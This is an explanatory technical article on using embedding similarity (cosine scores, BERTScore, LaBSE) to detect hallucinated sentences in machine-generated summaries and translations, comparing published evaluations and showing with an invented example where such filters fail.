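# Semantic-similarity filtering of hallucinated sentences in generated summaries

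## How a similarity filter decides which sentences to keep

A similarity filter checks a machine-written summary after a language model has finished it. It measures how close each summary sentence is in meaning to the source, the text that the model summarised, and deletes or marks sentences that score below a set threshold. This is meant to remove hallucinations, which are sentences that read well but that the source does not support. The filter needs only the two finished texts and a second, usually much smaller, model that turns sentences into numbers. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, sort the known ways of detecting hallucinations into five families and place such comparisons in the embedding-based family. They rate that family as robust at capturing differences in meaning, but warn that it can weaken on unfamiliar subject matter and in languages with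 little training data.

Suppose a local newspaper prints this short report:

> (1) The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street library. (2) The library had 14,000 visits last year. (3) Its roof needs repairs costing £240,000. (4) New heating would cost another £60,000. (5) The council has £90,000 to spend on building repairs this year.

A language model summarises it in three sentences:

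> (A) The Mill Street library drew 14,000 visits last year. (B) Staff at the library plan to strike over the closure. (C) Its repair bill is more than three times what the council can spend on such work this year.

Sentence B is unsupported, since the report mentions neither staff nor a strike. Sentence C has no counterpart in the report either, but readers can infer it because the repairs come to £300,000 and the budget is £90,000.

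### What counts as unsupported

Whether a sentence is hallucinated depends on the source document, regardless of what is true in the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary hallucinated if it contains a span of words that the source document does not support. They exempt paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. By this definition, sentence C is not a hallucination, and sentence B would still be one even if the staff walked out the next morning. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, use "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with the world.

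A summary can add a fact that is true but missing from the source. One system that Maynez and colleagues examined correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. They would accept such additions when they are true and improve the summary. A similarity filter cannot make this exception because it compares sentences only with the source. On their data, this strictness would have removed little true material. In their sample of 500 BBC articles, people found hallucinations in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the added material was false. These percentages describe only that generation of systems, which predates today's language models.

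Unsupported content either contradicts the source, which researchers call "intrinsic" hallucination, or adds to it, which they call "extrinsic", though usage varies. Ji and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, the summary gives 2021 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, while the source gives 2019. In the second, the summary states that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, while the source mentions trials but not China. Maynez and colleagues instead call a hallucination intrinsic when it misuses material from the document, whether or not the document contradicts the result. They count "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because the article contains every element of the phrase but never confirms the combination. Under the definition Ji and colleagues use, the same phrase would be extrinsic. Counts of the two types are therefore not always comparable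 across papers.

### From two texts to a grid of scores

The filter first splits the source and the summary into sentences. In *FFCI*, a framework for evaluating summaries, Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020) also tried clause-sized pieces and whole documents as units.

An embedding model then converts each sentence into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the SONAR model, which represents each sentence with 1,024 numbers, to check text against large collections of documents.

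Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, described a widely used method for making such lists. They started from BERT, a language model that outputs one list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and averaged the token lists to get a single list for the sentence. On seven standard tests, the similarity of the averaged lists had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, below the 0.61 of an older method that averages fixed word vectors. The correlation rose to 0.75 after they trained the network on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

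The recipe's main attraction was speed. BERT alone reads two sentences together and scores the pair, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on the hardware of the time. With embeddings, the model runs once per sentence and finishes in about five seconds. A filter saves time in the same way, since checking an eight-sentence summary against a 40-sentence source takes 48 runs instead of 320. But because the model processes each sentence separately, it cannot match the words of one against the words of the other. Reimers and Gurevych saw the effect when they tested their method on arguments about topics absent from training. Its correlation with human ratings was about seven points lower than that of BERT reading both sentences together.

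With the embeddings in hand, the filter compares every summary sentence with every source sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator is the product of the lists' vector lengths, and dividing by it leaves only direction to affect the result. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 24, the denominator is 5 × 5, and the cosine is 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means opposite directions.

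The results fill a grid with a row for each summary sentence and a column for each source sentence. The simplest filter keeps the highest value in each row. Writing $t_i$ for a summary sentence, $x_j$ for a source sentence and $e(\cdot)$ for the embedding, the score is

$$s(t_i)=\max_j \cos\big(e(t_i),e(x_j)\big)$$

and the decision rule, for a threshold $\tau$, is

$$\text{keep } t_i \text{ if } s(t_i)\ge\tau;\qquad \text{drop or flag } t_i \text{ if } s(t_i)<\tau.$$

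Some works reverse the scale. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) compares a whole answer with each retrieved document and subtracts the highest cosine similarity from one, so a high score means the answer is suspect. The arithmetic is otherwise the same.

A best-match score measures a summary sentence's support from only one source sentence. Koto and colleagues instead average the scores of the $n$ best matches, because a summary sentence may draw on several source sentences. In their preliminary trials on news summaries, $n=3$ worked best for sentence similarity.

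A filter can either drop or flag sentences that fall below the threshold. Dropping them produces a clean text without human effort, but readers can't see when a sentence has been wrongly removed. Flagging leaves the sentence in place for someone to check. A filter can also use two thresholds. Kersting and colleagues do this with a related score, accepting text at one end of the scale, rejecting it at the other, and marking everything between as "unsure".

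### Matching tokens instead of sentences

A finer-grained alternative compares tokens and never forms a sentence embedding. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it for grading machine translations and image captions against human-written references. In a filter, the source takes the reference's place. Each token gets its own embedding, which depends on the words around it, and each token in the summary sentence $t$ pairs off with its most similar token in the source text $x$. The average of those best matches is BERTScore precision:

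$$P=\frac{1}{|t|}\sum_{w\in t}\;\max_{w'\in x}\cos(w,w')$$

BERTScore recall instead compares each source token with its best match in the summary, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision suits a filter best because a summary omits most of the source by design, which lowers recall. Koto and colleagues nevertheless used F1, computed between single sentences.

Precision averages the match scores of all the tokens in a sentence, so a small error lowers it only slightly. In an invented twelve-token sentence where eleven tokens match at 0.95 and a wrong name matches at 0.40, precision is 0.90, compared with 0.95 for a sentence without the error. Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that makes rare tokens count for more, which helps when the error is in an unusual name.

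Raw scores fall within a narrow part of the scale. Rescaling spreads them out by replacing each raw score $P$ with $(P-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million randomly paired sentences. If $b$ were 0.83, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.41. The order of the sentences stays the same, so rescaling alone catches no additional errors, but a threshold set for raw scores can't be applied to rescaled ones.

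### The library example, scored

The table below shows the sentence-level method applied to the library summary. All the numbers are invented. The last row comes from a second draft, in which the model swapped two digits and wrote that the library had 41,000 visits.

| Summary sentence | (1) Vote | (2) Visits | (3) Roof | (4) Heating | (5) Budget | Best match | Mean of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
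| A: 14,000 visits | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| B: strike | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| C: repair bill | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| A, second draft: 41,000 visits | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.65 on the best match, the filter keeps A and correctly drops the sentence about the invented strike. It also drops C, whose best match is only 0.56 because it combines information from three source sentences and closely resembles none of them. In the second draft, the false visitor figure lowers sentence A's score by only 0.02, so the filter keeps it and leaves the reader with a one-sentence summary that is wrong.

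Any threshold low enough to keep C also keeps B, because the strike scores higher than the repair bill. Averaging the best three matches puts C above B, and a threshold of 0.50 on the last column then keeps C and drops B. However, averaging also lowers the score of a faithful near-copy of one source sentence, from 0.93 to 0.66 in the first row, and would lower it further in an article with fewer related sentences. Both rules keep the sentence with the wrong figure.

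### Why a high score is weaker than support

The filter keeps the wrong figure partly because of how similarity is defined. Researchers grade embedding models against human ratings, and *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the scale behind many of those ratings. It runs from 0, for no overlap in meaning, to 5, for equivalence. Two sentences can score 3, "roughly equivalent", even if important information differs or is missing. A sentence saying that a flock flew out of the nest and one saying that it flew into the nest score 2. The scale measures degrees of overlap by design, and the paper contrasts it with entailment, the yes-or-no question of whether one text follows from another. Even a model that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would rate false sentences as partly similar to the source.

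Real models are less discriminating than the raters. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. A model passed if the correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result they report for any model and number format was about 74%, for decimals such as 0.8. Their task is harder than a filter's in one respect, because a model has to work out that 20 exceeds 15, while a filter compares a figure with the same figure or a different one. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a changed digit to affect a sentence's score much.

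Negation causes a similar problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity, and attributes this to embedding methods learning meaning from surrounding words. A sentence and its negation tend to appear in much the same contexts.

Symmetry is a separate difficulty, and a better-trained embedding would not remove it. Swapping $u$ and $v$ leaves the cosine unchanged, but whether one sentence supports another depends on their order. If the source contains "The council voted to close the library and sell the site," then "The council voted to close the library" is a safe summary of it. If the source contains only the shorter sentence, the sale in the longer one is invented. The cosine is the same in both cases. *AWE* (2018), a paper on word embeddings for entailment, makes the general point that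 a symmetric distance cannot faithfully model a relation that depends on the order of the two texts.

In *Sentence Representations via Gaussian Embedding*, Yoda, Tsukagoshi and colleagues (2023) represent a sentence as a region with a centre and a spread instead of a point. To capture which sentence entails the other, they measure closeness with a formula whose value depends on the order of the two sentences. Cosine similarity on ordinary embeddings can't show this direction because it is the same in either order. Given pairs in which one sentence entails the other, a version of their model picked the right direction 93% of the time on average over three test sets, but always guessing that the longer sentence entails the shorter one scores 81% alone.

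A filter searches the source for a match to each summary sentence, never the reverse, so it doesn't penalize a summary for what it leaves out. The individual comparisons in the grid are still symmetric, so the extra clause about a sale affects the similarity score equally whether it appears in the summary sentence or the source sentence.

Vig, Kryściński and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMVIS*, a tool for inspecting summaries, drew a map that makes the filter's underlying assumption visible. It sorts summaries by how much of the source's wording they share and by how close they come to its meaning:

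| | High semantic similarity | Low semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **High word overlap** | Extraction: copies the source | Misinterpretation: reuses the source's words and gets the meaning wrong |
| **Low word overlap** | Abstraction: rephrases and condenses | Hallucination: brings in information absent from the source |

A similarity filter separates sentences by column only, regardless of row. It works to the extent that faithful sentences fall in the left column and unsupported ones in the right. The invented strike falls in the right column, as expected. Sentence C is an abstraction, but its score also places it in the right column, with the hallucinations. The sentence with 41,000 visits is a misinterpretation, but it misstates the source in the source's own words, so its score places it in the left column with the copies. The filter works best on added content that strays from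 the topic and worst on contradictions that reuse the source's vocabulary.

Vig and colleagues found that the assumption can fail for single words too. They compared generated summaries of a news article with its reference summary, which contained the name Timothy. One system had correctly written "man", which matched "Timothy" best, with a similarity of 0.21. Another had invented a person called David, and "David" matched "Timothy" at 0.28, so the made-up name scored higher than the accurate description. They examined only this one article by hand, and compared the summaries with a reference summary instead of the source, but a filter that matches tokens uses the same kind of score. They expected the similarity scores to be unreliable at times, so their tool lets a user hover over a word to inspect its closest matches.

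### Counting a filter's errors

To measure a filter, people first label a set of summary sentences as supported or unsupported, and the filter then runs on the same set. Suppose it produces these invented counts:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, or recall, is the share of unsupported sentences that the filter flags, here 35 of 50, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of supported sentences that it flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are unsupported, here 35 of 130, or 27%. Deleting the flagged sentences would reduce the share of unsupported sentences in the text from 5% to under 2%, but nearly three of every four deleted sentences would be supported ones.

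Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If half of the 1,000 sentences were unsupported and the other two rates stayed the same, the filter would flag 350 unsupported sentences and 50 supported ones, for a precision of 88%. Precision measured on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to the filter's precision on summaries where errors are rare.

Raising the threshold flags more hallucinated sentences and more faithful ones, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate both rise. A common way to choose a threshold is to try many values on labelled examples and take the one with the highest F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) used a similar method for a Gemini embedding model. It compared machine-extracted hypotheses with human-written ones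 and arrived at a threshold of 0.89, where F1 peaked at 0.72. One faulty extraction, which had replaced the central idea of the original hypothesis, scored 0.875, so a slightly lower threshold would have accepted it. There is also no customary value. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) found settings from 0.30 to 0.95 in nine software components that apply a fixed cosine threshold.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported sentence ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table of counts shows only whether each sentence was flagged, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Of the 47,500 possible pairs of one unsupported and one supported sentence, the flag ranks 29,925 correctly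 and ties on 16,150. The underlying scores would break those ties and could raise or lower the AUROC.

In the library example, the choice of score affects how well the filter separates supported sentences from unsupported ones. The two drafts contain two supported sentences (the true visitor figure and the repair bill) and two unsupported ones (the strike and the false visitor figure), which makes four pairs of one supported and one unsupported sentence. The best match ranks two of the four pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5. The mean of the best three matches ranks three correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75, but still places the false visitor figure above the repair bill.

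## News summaries: two early tests that disagree

In 2020, two groups compared similarity scores with people's judgments of whether a news summary was faithful to its article. Koto and colleagues found that a similarity score tracked the judgments better than any other measure they considered. Durmus, He and Diab, in *FEQA*, found that much the same score barely tracked them. The summaries came from systems older than today's language models, but the disagreement is still useful because much of it comes from choices that anyone building a filter has to make.

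### Averaging the best matches

Koto and colleagues worked with XSum, a collection of BBC articles. The target summary of each article is the journalist's introductory sentence, so a system trained on XSum learns to condense an article into one sentence. It also learns to add details, because some introductory sentences contain information that the rest of the article doesn't. In one example from Durmus and colleagues, the introductory sentence gave a politician's first name and party post, which appeared nowhere else in the article.

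The human judgments came from Maynez and colleagues. They covered 2,000 machine summaries, one from each of four systems for each of 500 articles. Three annotators marked any unsupported words in each summary, after practising in two pilot rounds.

For a summary sentence $t_i$, Koto and colleagues compute its similarity $m$ to every source sentence $x_j$ and average the $n$ highest values:

$$A_n(t_i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in \mathrm{top}_n(i)} m(t_i,x_j)$$

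Here $\mathrm{top}_n(i)$ is the set of the $n$ source sentences most similar to $t_i$. With $n=1$, $A_n$ is the best-match score from the library example. A summary's score is the average of $A_n$ over its sentences. XSum summaries have only one sentence, so each score in this test applies to a single sentence, as it would in a filter.

They tried several measures for $m$ and calculated the Pearson correlation of each with the human judgments. A Pearson correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Similarity between sentence embeddings, the kind of score the simplest filter uses, reached 0.260. ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that two texts share, did better, at 0.361. BERTScore, which matches tokens, reached 0.178 or 0.476, depending on the language model and the layer that supplied the embeddings.

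Picking out the best matches made a large difference. Word overlap and BERTScore both had correlations slightly below zero when each summary was compared with the whole article. The BERTScore setting that reached 0.178 using the best three sentences reached only −0.034 using the whole article.

### Which layer won, and on which data

Each layer of a model such as BERT produces a new embedding for every token, and BERTScore can use the embeddings from any layer. The score of 0.178 came from layer 24 of RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. Koto and colleagues took that layer to be the setting that BERTScore's designers recommended. Layer 13 of the same model averages 0.45 over the four summarisation systems. Changing the layer therefore made more difference than choosing between word overlap and sentence embeddings.

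The winning score of 0.476 came from layer 10 of the smaller RoBERTa-base. Koto and colleagues chose that layer after trying the layers of 19 models on the 2,000 annotated summaries, and they reported its correlation on those same summaries, with no separate test set. They ranked the layers separately for each of the four summarisation systems and took the one with the best average rank, which they thought made cross-validation unnecessary. But the four systems summarised the same 500 articles, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement across different articles would be.

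The choice of layer 10 is probably not a fluke, because BERTScore's designers had already picked it for RoBERTa-base using machine translations rather than summaries. But the choice of RoBERTa-base over the other 18 models did depend on the test data. Koto and colleagues also list results for seven models at the layers the designers had picked. Averaged over the four systems, these results range from 0.178 to 0.476, with a median of 0.38. Someone who picked one of these models without labelled summaries to guide the choice could expect to do about as well as by counting shared words.

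### A second test finds almost nothing

Durmus and colleagues took output from four systems trained on CNN/DailyMail and three trained on XSum. CNN/DailyMail is a collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights. Its summaries average nearly four sentences and stay much closer to the article's wording than XSum's do.

The researchers tested only some of the sentences the systems wrote. They first removed sentences that copied a source sentence, or an unbroken stretch of one, because such sentences are very likely to be faithful. Crowd workers then screened out nonsense, because workers in a pilot study had often disagreed on whether an incoherent sentence, such as one in which Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3, was faithful. A sentence was kept only if at least four of five workers could make sense of it. Workers then judged a sample of the remaining sentences against the source.

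Durmus and colleagues compared measures on 748 sentences from CNN/DailyMail and 286 from XSum. For BERTScore, they scored each summary sentence against every source sentence and kept the maximum, which worked better than averaging over the whole article. The correlation with human judgment was 0.111 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.101 on XSum, and the XSum figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their own method reached 0.320 and 0.263. It turns a summary sentence into questions, has a second model answer them from the source, and checks whether the answers match.

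In one of their examples, the source sentence describes the black poplar as one of the UK's rarest native trees, with only 2,500 thought to remain. The summary sentence is about Northern Ireland's "first trees" appearing in a Welsh architecture trust's list of the year's best trees. The sentences share little beyond their subject, but BERTScore gave them 83%. Durmus and colleagues conclude that the measure tends to give high scores to sentences with overlapping concepts even when their content differs.

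The figure is weaker evidence against BERTScore than it looks. If randomly paired sentences averaged 0.83, as in the rescaling example, this pair would rescale to almost zero. A filter with a threshold of 0.90 would drop the sentence. The low correlations are stronger evidence than this one example because they reflect how BERTScore ranked hundreds of sentences.

| Measure | Koto and colleagues: XSum, 2,000 summaries | Durmus and colleagues: XSum, 286 sentences | Durmus and colleagues: CNN/DailyMail, 748 sentences |
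|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings | 0.260 | – | – |
| Overlap of single words | 0.361 | −0.026 | 0.120 |
| Overlap of word pairs | 0.311 | −0.058 | 0.133 |
| BERTScore | 0.178 or 0.476 | 0.101 | 0.111 |
| Question answering | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.320 |
| Entailment model (rank correlation) | 0.431 | −0.039 | 0.037 |

The two papers used different question-answering methods and different entailment models. The 0.431 figure comes from Maynez and colleagues, and Koto and colleagues reprint it for comparison.

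### Where the gap comes from

The choice of layer explains most of the gap between the BERTScore results on XSum. Durmus and colleagues report no search over layers and appear to have used the public BERTScore tool with its default settings. Their correlation of 0.101, based on only 286 sentences, has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.21. Koto and colleagues' untuned correlation of 0.178 falls inside that range, so the untuned results are compatible, but their tuned correlation of 0.476 is far above it.

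The two papers differ even more on word overlap, which has no layers to tune, with correlations of 0.361 and −0.026. This is partly because they combined the source sentences differently. Koto and colleagues averaged the best two matches. Durmus and colleagues averaged over every sentence in the article, about 33 of them in XSum, so a good match with one or two sentences hardly moved the score. But when Durmus and colleagues used only the single best match, it correlated even less well, so the sentences or the labels must also account for some of the difference.

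One likely cause of the disagreement is that Durmus and colleagues screened out many nonsensical sentences, while Maynez and colleagues had no such step. For two of the three XSum systems, workers judged the output meaningful in only 66% and 71% of their votes. A garbled sentence is usually unfaithful and may also match the article poorly, which makes it easy to detect with a similarity score.

The labels differ too. Koto and colleagues chose labels from trained annotators partly because they doubted the crowd-sourced ones, for which they found no quality control. On XSum, about 70% of the crowd workers agreed with the majority verdict on a typical sentence. Errors in the labels pull every correlation towards zero, but they can't be the whole explanation, since the question-answering method reached 0.263 on the same labels. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time, so how much each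 contributed is unknown.

Excluding copied sentences matters more on CNN/DailyMail. One of the four systems copied 35% of its sentences whole and took another 34% as unbroken stretches of a source sentence. A similarity filter would give nearly all of these a very high score and keep them, usually correctly. Durmus and colleagues left them out and so measured performance only on the hard cases. A filter run on all of that system's output would look better than the reported 0.111. The exclusion cannot explain the XSum result, because the XSum systems copied no sentences this way.

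The two collections may also need different values of $n$. A one-sentence summary of a whole article tends to draw on several source sentences, which favours averaging the three best matches ($n=3$). In CNN/DailyMail, one system produced more than half of its sentences by deleting words from a single source sentence, and for those it makes more sense to use the best match alone ($n=1$). Koto and colleagues had no faithfulness annotations for CNN/DailyMail when they ran their test, so their preference for $n=3$ is based only on XSum. They left trials on longer articles and summaries to later work.

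### Entailment gives conflicting results as well

A filter has to decide whether the source supports a sentence, and entailment models test this more directly than similarity scores do. Maynez and colleagues found that entailment correlated with faithfulness better than word overlap or BERTScore did, with a rank correlation of 0.431. But Durmus and colleagues found almost no relation between entailment and faithfulness on either collection.

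The two tests used different models. Durmus and colleagues used ESIM, which dates from 2017 and predates BERT. They suggest that models trained on the entailment datasets of the time rely on shortcuts such as shared words, and so label as supported any sentence that overlaps heavily with the source. This explanation fits CNN/DailyMail better than XSum, where summaries share few words with the article whether or not they are faithful. Later and much larger entailment models did well on both collections, which suggests that the near-zero result was mostly due to ESIM.

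The best BERTScore setting that Koto and colleagues found had a rank correlation of 0.474, compared with 0.431 for entailment on the same summaries. They chose the BERTScore model and layer on the test data, so a lead of 0.04 is too small to show which method is better.

### Copied and reworded summaries

A later benchmark, *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022), shows more clearly how BERTScore's performance depends on the kind of summary. It converts 11 existing datasets to a common format in which each text is labeled as consistent or inconsistent with its source. Five of the datasets contain news summaries. *TRUE* reports AUROC for BERTScore precision, computed with a newer model, DeBERTa. The last column below gives the AUROC for a simple count of shared words.

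| Dataset | News collection | Summaries | Supported | BERTScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | Both | 671 | 33.2% | 0.843 | 0.761 |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 1,600 | 81.6% | 0.772 | 0.614 |
| QAGS | CNN/DailyMail | 235 | 48.1% | 0.691 | 0.638 |
| Maynez and colleagues | XSum | 2,500 | 10.2% | 0.628 | 0.462 |
| QAGS | XSum | 239 | 48.5% | 0.495 | 0.511 |

BERTScore does fairly well on CNN/DailyMail and poorly on XSum, where it is no better than chance on one dataset. The fourth row uses the same annotations as the 0.476 correlation, plus judgments of the journalists' own sentences.

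Differences in word overlap may explain why. In the two CNN/DailyMail datasets, supported summaries share more words with the article than unsupported ones do (0.28 against about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1). In the two XSum datasets, both kinds score about 0.08. A drop in similarity is a sign that a system has departed from the source if it mostly copies, but not if it rewords everything, because faithful sentences then look just as distant as invented ones.

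The highest figure in the table should be read with caution because FRANK mixes the two collections, and XSum summaries are both less similar to their articles and more often wrong. A score can therefore do well partly by separating the two collections, which would not help a filter used on only one of them. The CNN/DailyMail figures are for whole summaries, which count as supported only if every sentence is supported, so they do not translate directly to single sentences.

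Even on CNN/DailyMail, the result depends on how obvious the errors are. The test set *BUMP* (2022) pairs faithful summaries with unfaithful versions that differ by a small edit, like the 41,000 visits in the library example. A range of automatic measures had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.7 on these pairs, while the same kinds of measure mostly reach 0.7 to 0.9 on the datasets in *TRUE* that draw on CNN/DailyMail.

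### From a correlation to a threshold

A filter has to keep or drop each sentence, and a score's correlation with human judgment does not determine what threshold to use. If every score rose by 0.1, the correlation would stay the same, but a filter with a fixed threshold would start keeping sentences it used to drop. Honovich and colleagues reported AUROC because correlations, especially those between whole systems' average scores, are a poor guide to yes-or-no decisions about single texts.

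A rough conversion of these correlations into catch rates assumes that the human labels are yes or no, that half the sentences are unsupported, and that the scores of supported and unsupported sentences follow two bell curves of equal width. Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.476 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.78, and a filter that wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences would catch about 42% of unsupported ones. With a correlation of 0.11, the filter would catch 14%, compared with 10% if it flagged sentences at random.

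Correlations are hard to compare across datasets with different error rates. If 90% of the sentences were unsupported, as in the XSum annotations, a correlation of 0.476 would correspond to a catch rate of about 70% at the same false alarm rate. These figures are only illustrations, because they assume that scores follow bell curves, and real scores may not.

AUROC also leaves the choice of threshold open. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) retested the measures on nine of the datasets in *TRUE*, fitting each measure's threshold for one dataset on the other eight, as a practitioner without labels for new data would have to. On SummEval, BERTScore still had a respectable AUROC of 0.772, but only 21.3% of its decisions were right. Since 81.6% of those summaries are supported, flagging every summary would be right 18.4% of the time. The threshold from the other datasets was evidently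 so high that almost nothing passed. When Honovich and colleagues tuned the threshold on SummEval itself, accuracy rose to 73.7%, still below the 81.6% from keeping every summary. However, they tuned it to balance catching errors against keeping supported summaries, not to maximize accuracy.

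## Machine translation: a task where sentence similarity works

The strongest result in favour of sentence similarity comes from translation, not summarisation. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) compared German sentences with their machine translations into English. The better of their two embedding models separated hallucinations from other translations with an AUROC of 0.917. On the news summaries in *TRUE*, BERTScore's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.84. The difference comes partly from the translation errors, which were much cruder than those in most summaries, and partly from the task.

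### The translations and their errors

Earlier work had put the rate of hallucinations in translation at only 0.2% to 2%, so a random sample would contain few. For *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Guerreiro, Voita and Martins instead ran ten detection methods over more than a million translations by one German-to-English system. They picked 3,415 suspicious ones for professional translators to label. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations among these, 1,044 translations with less severe errors and 2,048 correct ones.

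A hallucination here means a translation detached from its source. The translators distinguished three kinds:

| Kind | What the German sentence says | What the system wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Go up to the rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Strongly detached | Bus and underground tickets are too expensive, especially in Stockholm | A hotel is in central Stockholm, near the station |
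| Oscillatory (repeats itself) | When the rules make a compromise impossible, this is called aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |

Mistranslated names and dates count as lesser errors because the output is still an attempt to translate something in the source. The false figure of 41,000 library visits would also count as a lesser error, so a detector that flagged it would score lower on this test. Both embedding models missed most of the lesser errors. The AUROC of 0.917 therefore does not show whether a detector can catch wrong names and figures, which a summary filter also needs to do.

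### Two embedding models and a two-way entailment test

LASER and LaBSE are embedding models that cover many languages, so a German sentence and its English translation should get similar lists of numbers. For both models, the score is the cosine similarity of source and translation. The third measure uses an entailment model trained on XNLI, a set of examples in 15 languages. Dale and colleagues ran it in both directions and multiplied the results. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y$, the score is

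$$P(x \text{ entails } y)\times P(y \text{ entails } x)$$

The product is high only if each sentence follows from the other, which means that they say the same thing.

The baseline was the translation system's confidence, measured as the average log-probability it assigned to the words in its output. Guerreiro and colleagues had found that this was the best detector that works without a human translation. The table gives each measure's AUROC and its precision at the threshold that catches 90% of the hallucinations.

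| Measure | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| Two-way entailment | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| System's own confidence | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |

LaBSE and LASER use the same formula, yet LASER had a lower AUROC than the baseline. Dale and colleagues attribute the gap between the two to training, since LaBSE learned by ranking candidate translations of a sentence, which is close to what a detector does. The choice of embeddings mattered a great deal, as did the choice of layer for BERTScore.

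LaBSE was also the only measure that clearly scored full hallucinations below partial ones, and partial ones below everything else. The entailment scores bunched near 0 and 1, so they indicated little about how serious an error was.

### What 25.9% precision means for deletion

To catch 90% of the hallucinations (about 291 of 323), LaBSE has to flag about 1,120 translations, a precision of 25.9%. Deleting everything it flagged would reduce the share of hallucinations from 9.5% to about 1.4%, but it would also remove a third of the collection, including about 830 translations with no hallucination. Some of those 830 have lesser errors.

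These proportions would change on ordinary output. Hallucinations are much rarer there, which lowers precision. But the 3,092 other translations in this test were included because some detector had flagged them, and ordinary translations should be easier to pass. We can't tell from this test which effect is larger.

For fully detached hallucinations alone, about seven in ten flags are correct. That result may depend on a few stock phrases. Guerreiro and colleagues found only 44 distinct outputs among the fully detached translations. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) found the sentence about friendly staff 104 times in 380 examples from the same data.

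Dale and colleagues proposed replacing flagged translations rather than deleting them. The system translates the source sentence ten more times with parts of its network randomly switched off, and the pipeline keeps the version with the highest LaBSE similarity to the source. They tested this on 200 translations, 55% of which were hallucinated. Human annotators found that choosing by LaBSE cut hallucinations by a factor of about three. False alarms do little harm with this approach. When Guerreiro and colleagues tried a similar pipeline with other scores, almost all the translations that had been correct stayed correct.

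### Why equivalence suits translation and not summaries

A translation should carry all the content of its source sentence and nothing else, so additions and omissions are both errors. A good translation and its source entail each other. This equivalence is symmetric, so the symmetry of cosine similarity is not a problem here. Two-way entailment flagged many translations that left out part of the source, and LaBSE flagged some. Translators would want to see these omissions, but an omission is not in itself an error in a summary, which leaves things out on purpose.

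*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) is a set of labelled translations in 18 language directions. In one example, the English input says that the discovery of a man's tomb in 1922 made him famous and that robbers had left it almost untouched. The Spanish output includes only the first part, which makes it a faulty translation but a good summary, and its LaBSE score is 0.79. Another output adds the Spanish for "of Representatives" to "Speaker of the House". The annotators marked the extra words as hallucinated, but the pair's LaBSE score is 0.96. A threshold between the two scores would remove the faithful shortening and keep the addition.

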